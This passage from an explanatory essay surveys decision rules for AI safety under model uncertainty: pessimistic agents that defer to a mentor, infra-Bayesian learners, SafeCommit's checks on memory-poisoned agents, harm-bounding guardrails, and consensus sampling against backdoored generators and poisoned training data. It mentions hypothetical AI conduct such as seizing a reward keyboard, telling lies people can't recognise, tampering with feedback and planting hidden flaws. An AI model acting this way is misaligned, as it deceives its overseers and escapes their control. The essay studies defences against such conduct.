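The first two results depend on the models in the kept set coming to agree with the truth about what follows from the agent's behaviour. If the mentor could keep doing much better than the agent, the agent would keep deferring and would learn enough from the mentor's actions to catch up. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

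The proof of the third result uses an imaginary twin of the true world model. The twin makes the same predictions as the truth until $E$ happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so the twin keeps a constant share of the truth's weight. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays in the kept set. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent either finds something better to do or calls the mentor. If $w_E$ is the twin's weight at the start, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

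$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If the twin has a starting weight of one in a thousand, a $\beta$ of 0.99999 keeps the risk to 1% at most. More complicated events have twins with smaller starting weights, so they need a $\beta$ even closer to 1.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to describe $E$. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" in a forum post with the same title as the paper. Designers would need only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether that event has occurred. He also points out that the guarantee covers actions that bring about $E$ immediately. Taking an action that will eventually lead to $E$ is a separate event, which may be harder to compute.

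### What the proofs assume

The results hold in environments with no fixed list of states and no guarantee that mistakes are reversible, which is unusual in this field. They still need quite a lot:

- The true environment is among the agent's world models, and the mentor's real policy is among its models of the mentor. Both lists can be infinite but must be countable, and every entry starts with a positive weight. (Whether anyone can trust a list to contain the truth is a problem for all the rules so far.)
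- There are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future ones.
- The rewards the agent really receives never fall below some positive minimum. Without this, it might go on calling the mentor forever, though the safety result would survive.
- The random margin in the fourth step is always positive, but it can be arbitrarily small and sometimes exceeds 1.
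- For the safety result, the list includes every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and a program can check for $E$ within related limits. Otherwise the twin might not be on the list.
- The mentor is there whenever the agent asks. Anyone who wants to conclude that a catastrophe won't happen must also trust the mentor not to cause it.

The first two results don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up. No one could run the agent, except with a very simple list of models, because the calculations are intractable. michaelcohen adds that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be with $\beta$ set high enough to make it trustworthy.

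He also offers an informal argument, which he thinks some readers might find more persuasive than the theorems. He expects much lower levels of $\beta$ to be enough for the behaviour it describes. Suppose an operator rewards an AI agent by typing scores on a keyboard. The agent could model its rewards as depending on how satisfied the operator is or on which keys someone presses, and both models fit all the evidence. An agent that leaned towards the keyboard model might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would notice that seizing the keyboard goes badly under the satisfaction model. It would satisfy the operator instead, which works under both models, so it would never have to find out which one is true. But Cohen and Hutter say that this is a motivation for their design and that they haven't settled the matter.

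### The same caution from averaging

A later agent, described in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), gets similar protection without taking a minimum over models. It is an ordinary Bayesian agent that averages over every environment a program could simulate. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent is getting high rewards, it believes that trying something new could raise them only slightly but could lower them as far as $-L$.

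If the agent assigns probability $q$ to getting $-L$ from now on, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)q$. A mentor takes over whenever that value drops to $-1$, which must happen by the time $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. If $L$ is 999, that threshold is a 0.2% chance of disaster. Bayesians wanted the dam operator to be cautious in the same way, by scoring the flood at −500 and leaving the probabilities alone.

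Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does, provided $L$ is large enough for the event's complexity. Each extra bit in the shortest program that detects the event doubles the $L$ that this guarantee requires. They also improve on the 2020 results by showing how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, which it matches on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The agent is still not computable, and it can't tell a good novelty from a bad one. Even so, the result weakens the case that only the worst-case rule can produce this kind of caution. Averaging can produce it too if the scale of values includes something terrible and the agent has an open mind about what might cause it.

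### An adversary that learns the world model

Cohen suggested in the 2020 post that a practical version might replace the minimum over models with an adversary, which would search for a simple model that fits the past and makes the agent's plan look bad. He develops the idea in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. The agent collects data by acting in the real world, and a second system, the adversary, trains a world model on that data. The model must predict the observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model, but within that limit the adversary tries to make it give the agent as little reward as possible. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. The designers set the degree of pessimism by deciding how much worse than the best model the adversary's predictions may be.

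For example, suppose the designers supply data in which every lie leads to the minimum reward. One model that fits the data predicts punishment for all lies. Another, which may fit just as well or better, predicts punishment only for lies that people can recognise. Ordinary training might settle on the second, and the agent would learn to tell lies that people can't recognise. The adversary selects the first because it predicts lower rewards. Cohen makes the same argument about an agent that tampers with its feedback.

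His argument about novel actions addresses the familiar worry that an AI system trained on ordinary situations may behave unpredictably in strange ones. Inside the adversary's model, the agent can try things no one has ever done, including lies subtler than any human has faced, and learn that it gains nothing from them. Such opportunities are then no longer new to the agent when it meets them in the real world.

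That seems right for the agent's policy, but the difficulty now lies with the adversary. The agent learns to avoid a subtle lie only if the adversary's model gives that lie a low reward, and the data contains no examples of lies that nobody noticed. Cohen answers that training pushes the adversary directly towards low rewards. But if that training fell short somewhere, the agent could practise lying successfully there. The 2020 theorems don't cover this case, because they assume the agent finds the exact minimum.

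An adversary with too much freedom can also find a model in which every action ends badly, and then the agent can't act. To prevent this, Cohen proposes adding data showing that ordinary actions turn out fine, making complicated models harder for the adversary to use, and being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?"

### Models that leave things open

All the agents discussed so far need at least one world model that gives the right probabilities for everything they observe. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, weakens this requirement. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies a version in which a model assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The actual outcome can be drawn from any distribution in the set, and that distribution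 can change each time, even in response to what the agent has done before.

Such a model can specify some things precisely and leave others open. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, fixed probabilities describe the motion of objects fairly well for a household robot, but the robot can't predict people that precisely, so its model gives only a range for what they might do. A model counts as true if the world always stays within its sets. Several models can therefore be true at once, including some that look like rivals. For example, one reservoir model might describe how fast the gates can lower the lake and leave the weather open, while another restricts only the weather.

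The agent values an action by its worst expected reward under a model, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) calls the set of distributions a credal set and uses the same rule to account for Ellsberg-style bets. The new requirement is that the agent must also learn which models are true. Appel and Kosoy measure its success against the best reward that a true model guarantees. An agent that does well by this measure for every model on its list will, on average, earn at least about as much as the highest reward guaranteed by any true model.

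For one standard kind of problem, the paper shows that the total shortfall over $T$ episodes grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, while the earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. With a hundred times as many episodes, the average shortfall per episode becomes ten times smaller under the new bound and less than five times smaller under the old one. The method isn't computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient one exists.

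Infra-Bayesianism also has a reply to the complaint that cautious choosers abandon their plans. In the earlier example, a player who plans to bet on black in Ellsberg's urn pays a small fee to make yellow a winning colour too, then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the player now ignores yellow and applies the worst-case rule, they will bet on red, because there might be no black balls. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a different update rule that keeps a record of what the excluded outcomes would have been worth.

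Let $y$ be the chance of yellow, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The excluded outcome was worth $y$, since yellow would have won. Including that value, a bet on red is worth $1/3+y$, which is 1/3 at worst, and a bet on black is worth $(2/3-y)+y$, which is 2/3 whatever $y$ is. The player therefore bets on black, as planned. A player who never paid the fee has no value from yellow to include and bets on red, also as planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could still object that a prize for yellow shouldn't affect anyone who knows the ball isn't yellow, but keeping to the plan requires letting it do so.

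### A first test

Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple repeated choices. In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average payout of at least 0.4. This is weak evidence for the rule because, as they acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would do the same. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors that put all their weight on one extreme case.

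In a second, more informative test, one machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents have to find out which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of deducting 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine is better, but none to whether the world is safe or risky, and plans for whichever of those worlds is worse.

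When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that started with the correct figure each suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1% of worlds were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, and its median regret was 609.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the other two. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse than the Bayesian one.

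So the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage came entirely from not having to supply a number that might be badly wrong. The Bayesian agent's error was extreme, and the infra-Bayesian agent was given a list that already included the trap. The software handles only small sets of hypotheses and only decisions without lasting consequences, so it couldn't yet plan a series of gate settings for the reservoir.

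## The case for acting only where every model agrees

The averaging rule and the worst-case rule always pick an action, even when every action ends badly under some plausible model. People who favour the unanimity rule think unresolved disagreement between models is a reason to hold back. Their rule allows an action only if it is acceptable under every plausible model, and otherwise stays with the default.

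Which actions pass depends on what "accepts" means. In the reservoir table, releasing some water scores at least 40 under all three models, so it passes if an action only has to score 40, but fails if it has to beat the standing schedule, which does better in a drought.

### Bewley's rule

The stricter test, against the default, comes from economics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, kept most of Savage's conditions but dropped the one that says a person can compare any two actions. Write $d$ for the default, and let $C$ again be the set of weightings under consideration. Someone who follows Bewley leaves $d$ for an action $a$ only if

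$$\sum_i w_i\,u(a,m_i)>\sum_i w_i\,u(d,m_i)\quad\text{for every } w \text{ in } C$$

If the operator can't rule out any weighting of the models, an action has to beat the standing schedule under every model, and none does. Holding the water loses to the schedule under heavy rain, 0 to 35. Releasing a lot loses under mild rain, 50 to 55, and under drought, 10 to 50. Releasing some wins by 10 points under mild rain and by 25 under heavy rain, but loses by 5 under drought. The operator therefore keeps to the schedule, even though its score under heavy rain is unacceptable.

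It doesn't take much knowledge to end the paralysis. An operator who is sure that the chance of drought is below two thirds can release some water, because doing so then has a higher average than the schedule. But knowing more can leave the operator with more than one acceptable option. Suppose mild rain is twice as likely as drought, and the chance of heavy rain is somewhere between 5% and 40%. Holding the water and releasing some now both beat the schedule under every weighting that fits these limits. Which of the two is better depends on whether the chance of heavy rain is above about 36%, so Bewley's rule allows either. Bewley concedes that this may look like a defect in a theory of choice, but suspects that real decisions are often indeterminate in the same way.

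Having no preference between two actions is different from finding them equally good. If releasing some and keeping the schedule were equally good, one extra point for releasing some would make it the better choice. But the extra point only raises its score under drought to 46, still below 50, so the operator who can't rule out any weighting keeps the schedule.

Bewley thought his theory explained why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. Two Bayesians who give different probabilities for heavy rain should both be glad to bet on it at odds in between. Under Bewley's rule, two people bet only if the lowest probability one takes seriously is higher than the highest the other takes seriously. An operator who puts heavy rain at 5% to 20% and a colleague who puts it at 15% to 70% could disagree about the gates, but they wouldn't bet on the rain because their ranges overlap.

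The usual objection is that people with gaps in their preferences are easy to exploit. Someone who finds three options incomparable might pay a little to swap the first for the second, then accept the third, then go back to the first, and end up where they started with less money. Staying with the default unless another option is better under every weighting prevents this, because each swap is then an improvement by the person's own standards, and a series of improvements can't lead back to the start.

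So the outcome depends heavily on the default. Bewley calls the attachment to the status quo an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. For example, suppose a flood insurance policy costs $20 and pays $100 after a flood, and a homeowner puts the chance of a flood between 10% and 40%. The expected payout is then between $10 and $40. A homeowner without the policy doesn't buy it, because it might be worth only $10, while one who already has it keeps it, because it might be worth $40. Someone using the worst-case rule chooses to be insured in either position, because going without could mean an expected loss of $40.

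A default can also result from bad planning. In one of Bewley's examples, a person borrows money without considering the small chance that someone will later offer them insurance. When the offer comes, they decline because buying isn't better under every probability. Yet borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance would have been better under every probability, however unlikely the offer was.

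### SafeCommit: check, then act

For an AI agent that can delete files and send messages, waiting is often a harmless default. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies the unanimity rule to agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date, contradictory or planted by an attacker. Its system allows or blocks each action the agent proposes before the action can affect the outside world.

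In their example, a user asks an agent to delete some temporary files and send a note saying the job is done. The agent's memory says that a certain folder is disposable and that a certain address is the right one for the note. The evidence is compatible with three possible worlds:

- Both memories are correct, and both actions are safe.
- Someone has since started using the folder for shared results. Sending the note is safe, but deleting the files isn't.
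- The address is out of date or an attacker planted it. Sending the note is unsafe.

An agent that acts on its most likely world deletes the files and sends the note. SafeCommit holds off on both at first, because each action is unsafe in one of the worlds. It checks who owns the folder and whether the path now points somewhere else, and it looks up the address in a directory. If the address is right, it can send the note. If doubts about the folder remain, it can move the files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not settle whether the folder is safe to delete or whether the address is right.

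The full procedure has six steps:

1. Draw up a limited list of possible worlds from the agent's memories, current observations, recent tool results and the rules it works under.
2. Remove any world that contradicts hard evidence, such as an impossible timestamp.
3. Give each remaining world a score for how badly it fits the evidence, and drop those that score above a threshold.
4. Merge worlds that give the same verdict on every proposed action, since the differences between them don't matter here.
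5. If some action is safe in every world that is left, take it. If several are, choose the one with the best balance of reward and side effects.
6. If none is, run the check that should remove the most blocking worlds for its cost, and start again. When no check is worth running or the budget runs out, wait, ask a person or do nothing.

The designers set the threshold in step 3 using past cases in which they know which world was true. They score the true world in each case and set the threshold high enough to include all but a small fraction $\alpha$ of them. With 2,000 past cases and $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is the 1,901st lowest score. If new cases resemble the old ones, the true world survives step 3 with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

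Suppose the true world survives and an action is safe in every surviving world. The action is then safe in the true world. An unsafe action therefore requires that the true world has dropped out, which can happen in two ways. Step 1 may never have listed it, which has some probability $\beta$ (unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's $\beta$). Or step 1 listed it and step 3 dropped it, which has a probability of at most $(1-\beta)\alpha$. So

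$$P(\text{unsafe action})\le \beta+(1-\beta)\alpha\le\alpha+\beta$$

Past cases can keep $\alpha$ under control, but they provide no information about a world that no one thought to list. The bound also depends on the verdicts being right, meaning that an action marked as safe in a given world is safe there.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the procedure in a simulation with four kinds of unreliable memory: stale, conflicting, planted by an attacker, and based on permissions that have since changed. Each episode had three possible actions and three to six possible worlds, always including the true one. They set $\alpha$ at 5% and allowed at most two checks.

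| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Episodes in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 100% |
| Hold back when two worlds fit about equally well | 19.2% | 48.1% | 67.3% |
| Check one world at random, then trust the best-fitting | 4.8% | 95.2% | 100% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 47.2% |
| SafeCommit with checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 100% |

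Checks made SafeCommit's actions safer and let it finish its work. When it acted without checks, about one action in 19 was unsafe, compared with one in 38 when it could check. SafeCommit looks about as safe without checks in the table only because the percentages are shares of all episodes, and without checks it often does nothing. The checks added little overhead, averaging 0.55 per episode.

The random check reduced unsafe actions from 41.2% to 4.8% without requiring unanimity. Most of the improvement over trusting one world model therefore came from checking before acting, and requiring agreement roughly halved the unsafe actions that remained. However, the simulated checks were easy to run and never wrong, and real checks are unlikely to be both. For example, there is no easy way to check a storm that is still two days away.

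Akewar and Ranjan also tried leaving the true world off the list. When it was missing in about 10% of episodes, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, within the bound of 15.1%. The system still acted in every episode. The remaining worlds often agreed on an unsafe action, and the system could not tell from their agreement that the true world was missing.

Akewar and Ranjan's guarantee covers one action at a time. For an agent that takes twenty actions, a 5% limit on each gives no useful limit on the whole run, since the risks could add up to 100%. Designers could cap the total at 5% by allowing only 0.25% per action, but the agent would then have to keep more worlds, and it would be harder to find an action acceptable in all of them. Akewar and Ranjan present the simulation, which uses handwritten safety labels, as a test of the mechanism. They have not yet tried the mechanism on working agents.

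### A limit on the probability of harm

SafeCommit labels each action as safe or unsafe in each world. Often, though, we can say only that an action has a certain chance of causing harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that blocks an action when this chance is too high, even though nobody knows the true chance.

They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member's theory is correct, but no one knows whose. If the members average their estimates of the risk, the others can outweigh the one who is right. If they adopt the highest estimate, it can't be lower than the correct one. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the method needs a way to exclude far-fetched theories while keeping the correct one.

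Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their current probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\theta$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the kept set $K$ and the true theory $m^*$, and let $p_0$ be the probability that the true theory had at the start. If $\theta$ is less than $\delta p_0$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every action at every time:

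$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,m^*)\le\max_{m\in K}P(\text{harm}\mid a,m)$$

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's probability never rises on average as evidence comes in, although the probability itself can fall for a while through bad luck. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever growing twentyfold. With $\delta$ at 5%, the chance that the true theory ever falls below a twentieth of its starting probability is therefore at most 5%. As long as it stays above that level, its probability is greater than $\theta$, and any theory with a probability greater than $\theta$ is in the kept set.

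The guardrail allows an action only if its chance of harm is below some limit under every kept theory. If the true theory started with a probability of 10% and the designers want $\delta$ to be 5%, $\theta$ has to be below 0.005, so the guardrail must keep even theories with a probability of half a percent. The designers don't know which theory is true, so they also have to guess its starting probability.

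The paper gives a simpler bound for evidence that consists of independent draws from a fixed source. In that case, the guardrail needs to consider only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. With enough data, the true risk is no higher than that theory predicts. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent whose choices affect what it sees next, because that agent's observations aren't independent draws.

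Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent knew some features of each arm and had to learn how these affected the payout. Any payout above a set level made the machine explode and ended the game, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns.

With a small $\theta$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\theta$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. This is disappointing for the unanimity rule, because averaging is easier to compute and had no such guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems, since a simple theory can fit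 any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the guardrail allowed a 10% risk of death per turn. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has about a 7% chance of surviving.

This work led towards Scientist AI, the subject of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI would predict what will happen but have no goals of its own, and its predictions would be used to screen what other systems do. In the latest version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with the predicted harm from withholding it, and abstains if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. With a factor of two and a 1% chance of harm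 from withholding, it could release an answer with a risk of up to about 2%.

Like Bewley's rule, this test compares an action with the default, but it no longer requires unanimity. The predictor is meant to give the single probability that a Bayesian would reach by averaging over theories, so a theory that predicts disaster counts only in proportion to its weight. The main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might happen to produce a predictor that hides harm in a coordinated way, and limits the probability of this under certain assumptions about training. The guarantee is relative to what a Bayesian would believe given the data, so it doesn't cover cases where an honest predictor misses a hazard because the data don't reveal it.

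### Agreement between AI systems

All these methods need someone to list the possible worlds or theories and judge each action under them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) requires neither step. It starts with several AI systems, some of which may be faulty or hostile, and compares how likely each is to produce a given output.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* addresses hidden flaws. A piece of code or an image can look ordinary and still contain something harmful that no inspection can find. But a system that plants such a flaw is much more likely to produce that exact output than a sound system is. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) points out that many AI systems can calculate the probability that they would have produced a particular image, whereas nobody can look at a picture of a cat and work out the probability that they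 would have drawn exactly that picture.

Suppose there are $k$ systems, and the designers believe that at least $s$ of them are safe without knowing which. Consensus sampling then works like this:

1. Pick one of the systems at random and have it draft an output.
2. Ask every system for the probability that it would have produced that draft.
3. Accept the draft with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest answers divided by the average of all $k$.
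4. If the draft fails, start again. After $R$ failed rounds, abstain.

Take three systems with three possible outputs, and let $s$ be 2.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| System C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of all three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of accepting the draft | 75% | 67% | 0% |

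System C nearly always drafts output 3, but A and B would never produce it, so it is never used. If the designers had picked a system at random and used its answer, output 3 would have appeared 30% of the time.

In any one round, the chance of drafting and accepting a given output equals the average of its $s$ smallest probabilities. That is 0.3 for output 1 and 0.2 for output 2. Adding these up over all outputs gives the chance that a round succeeds:

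$$Z=\sum_y\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)$$

where $p_{(i)}(y)$ is the $i$-th smallest probability that any system gives to output $y$. Here $Z$ is 0.5. The procedure abstains only if all $R$ rounds fail, which has a probability of $(1-Z)^R$. After five rounds that is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The bound on risk follows from the same sum. Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs. The $s$ smallest probabilities for an output can't average more than the probabilities from any particular group of $s$ systems, including the safest ones. So the chance that a round returns something in $U$ is at most the average risk of the $s$ safest systems, and over $R$ rounds the total risk is at most $R$ times that average:

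$$P(\text{output in } U)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)$$

Here $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$-th smallest of the systems' probabilities of producing an output in $U$, the set of unsafe outputs. Nobody has to define $U$ in advance, because the bound holds for every set. If the safe systems would produce a certain flaw one time in a billion, five rounds raise that to at most five in a billion, whatever the hostile system does.

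The bound is no help for common faults. Kalai mentions that today's systems might give in to a manipulative user 5% of the time, and multiplying that by ten rounds gives a bound of 50%. The method suits faults that a sound system would almost never show by accident. It also depends on the systems having different faults. If A and B shared a fault that led both to output 2, the procedure would return it in about 39% of runs. Such coincidences do happen. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that four separately trained AI systems all gave the same wrong answer to 3% of a set of graduate science questions.

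The value of $s$ determines how much agreement the procedure requires. When $s = 1$, the procedure uses only the smallest probability, so every system has a veto.

| Safe systems assumed ($s$) | $Z$ | Abstains after five rounds | Returns output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 59% | never |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3% | never |
| 3 | 1 | never | 30% |

The top row is the strict unanimity rule. It protects the user even if only one system is safe, but it lets one hostile system block every answer by giving zero probability to whatever the others would produce. When $s$ is 2, the designers assume that two of the three are safe and get an answer far more often. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for a given $s$, no procedure can both abstain less often than theirs and have a lower worst-case multiplier on risk.

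A test of consensus sampling on images used three sources for each of 30 prompts, two ordinary and one that hid a number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time, while consensus sampling returned none. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

The test was easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two ordinary sources were the same image generator sampled twice, so they gave every picture the same probability. The doctored source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it easy to spot. Under those conditions $Z$ should be about one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results match these rates about as closely as 30 prompts allow. With so few prompts, the true rate of doctored images could still be as high as 12%.

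### When safe systems rarely overlap

Two sound systems that were trained separately may phrase the same answer differently. Suppose A and B each choose evenly among a million good phrasings, of which they share only a thousand, and a hostile C never produces any of these. The overlap between A and B, which is the sum over all outputs of the smaller of their two probabilities, is 0.001. Since C contributes nothing, $Z$ is half of that, or 0.0005, and after five rounds the procedure abstains 99.75% of the time. Lowering that to 50% takes nearly 1,400 rounds, which also multiplies the bound on risk by nearly 1,400. A one-in-a-billion flaw is still very unlikely to appear after that many rounds, but the bound no longer gives any useful assurance against a one-in-a-thousand flaw.

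Kalai and colleagues regard this as a central limitation. They cite earlier experiments in which language-generating systems overlapped little on long texts even though their developers had trained them the same way. The problem is much smaller for short, tightly specified answers. If the question is which of four gate settings to use, A and B can't differ in phrasing, and they overlap to the extent that they recommend the same setting.

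For longer outputs, the paper suggests making the systems more alike. A small, weak AI system, which seems unlikely to plant anything subtle, could do the writing, while the larger systems only supply short hints beforehand and check the result afterwards. Another option is to accept drafts more readily, which reduces abstention but weakens the bound in proportion. Nobody has yet shown that either works well enough for ordinary use.

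*Reliable Consensus Sampling*, a variant that *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces, gets rid of abstention altogether. It runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps a record of the rejected drafts. If every round fails, it takes the $s$ drafts that came closest to acceptance. For each of these it adds up the largest $k-s$ probabilities that any systems gave it, and it returns the draft with the highest total. The bound on risk gains an extra term:

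$$P(\text{output in } U)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)+(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

where $\rho(U)$ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper argues that the extra term becomes negligible as $R$ grows. That is right if the systems overlap well. But if $Z$ is 0.0005, the term stays close to $\rho(U)$ for hundreds of rounds, and by then the other term has grown as well.

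The last step can also release an output that consensus sampling would always block. In the example with three systems, all five rounds fail about 3% of the time. Output 3 is never accepted in those rounds, but it still makes the shortlist of two if at most one of the five rejected drafts is output 1 or 2, counting repeats separately. It then wins because system C gave it a probability of 0.9 and no system gave output 1 or 2 more than 0.6. This happens in about a third of the failed runs, or about 1% of all runs. A hostile system can make an output win this comparison just by giving it a very high probability.

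In experiments with simulated hostile systems, the variant had an average "safe rate" of 77.4%, compared with 12.6% for consensus sampling. The safe rate is the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe system, so every abstention lowers it, and consensus sampling abstained in 75.8% of runs. It returned an answer from an unsafe system in 11.7% of runs, compared with 22.6% for the variant. The variant is better for users who need an answer every time, since a larger share of its answers come from safe systems. If abstentions are acceptable, consensus sampling returns about half as many answers from unsafe systems.

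A third approach looks for agreement on each word, so two systems don't have to agree on a whole text. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who buys training data from several suppliers and can't tell which have included something harmful. The researchers train a separate copy of the same AI system on each supplier's data. The copies then write new training examples together, and a fresh copy of the original system learns from those examples.

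One of their methods for combining the copies works much like Bewley's rule, with the original system as the default. Suppose the original gives a word a 10% chance of coming next. If training has raised this to 30% in one copy and 20% in another, the method takes the smaller change and uses 20%. If one copy has gone up to 30% and the other has stayed at 10% or dropped to 5%, the copies don't agree on a direction, so the method keeps 10%. It then rescales the probabilities of all the words so that they add up to 1. When the copies disagree about a word, the system therefore falls back on the original and continues writing.

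In one test, two training datasets both taught the habit of ending every reply with a joke, and each also taught a different unwanted opening word. The final system kept the jokes and largely lost the opening words. In another test, the final system kept its skill at working out what users wanted and gave less of the unsafe medical advice that some of the data had taught. Narang and colleagues assume that more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than teach any single harmful one. The method cannot distinguish a useful skill that only one supplier teaches from a planted fault, and its strict version removes both.

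## The case for agreeing on the action and leaving the beliefs open

Suppose three people run the reservoir together. One is sure that heavy rain is coming, another is sure of mild rain, and the third is sure of drought. They agree on the scores in the table and on the standard of 40, so they disagree only about the weather. The one who expects heavy rain rejects the standing schedule and holding the water, the one who expects drought rejects releasing a lot, and the one who expects mild rain accepts every option. Releasing some water is the only option that nobody rejects.

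The unanimity rule picks the same action, but it is meant for someone who has listed several models and doesn't know which is true. These three each think they know. None of them has to admit that the others' models are plausible or assign them probabilities. They can sign the same order and keep arguing about the storm. People who favour this approach think that an argument about models can often wait, and that insisting on settling it first can block a decision everyone would have accepted.

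### Agreement on cases and agreement on principles

The idea is familiar in law. Judges on the same court often have incompatible theories of what the law is for, but they must decide many cases in little time and keep working together. Sunstein (1994) argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that they cope by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on who wins the case and on a narrow reason for it without settling the deeper theory. Sunstein (1995) adds in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when judges get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. At the reservoir, that would mean dropping the question of whether the climate is getting drier and asking how far to open the gates tonight.

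Most of Sunstein's examples concern principles, but some turn partly on facts. One person may want to protect an endangered species because it helps keep an ecosystem stable, and another because it might one day provide a medicine. Both could be right. At the reservoir, at least two of the three people must be wrong about the storm, so their agreement rests on shakier ground. (If their values differed too, it could even be spurious, with the two kinds of difference cancelling out.)

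People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Legislators who can't settle how safe a product must be may still pass a law requiring "a margin of safety" and leave a regulator to decide what that means. Such agreements can provide stability and flexibility, but the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) warns that they can also hide how much people disagree about particular cases. At the reservoir, a resolution to "manage the storm responsibly" would get three votes but wouldn't settle what to do with the gates.

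The political philosopher John Rawls was more hopeful about general agreements. He asked how a free society could last when its members had different religions and philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with divergent views of life as a whole still accept the same political conception of justice (Rawls 1989, *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*). Sunstein sees this idea as related to his own, but says he is mainly interested in judges who agree on a case despite disagreeing about general principles, while Rawls is mainly interested in citizens who agree on principles even if they disagree about particular cases.

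Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, also wanted an agreement that would hold from one generation to the next, whereas the three people at the reservoir need theirs to last only until the storm has passed. He thought a settlement based only on people's interests couldn't last for generations, because it would depend on circumstances that happened to coincide. The reservoir agreement is fragile in much the same way. If a new forecast rules out heavy rain, holding the water beats releasing some under both of the other models, and the reason for the compromise disappears. This fragility would be a serious defect in a constitution, but it is an advantage for a gate setting, because the three people should change the setting when the forecast changes.

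### Agreeing on decisions before assumptions

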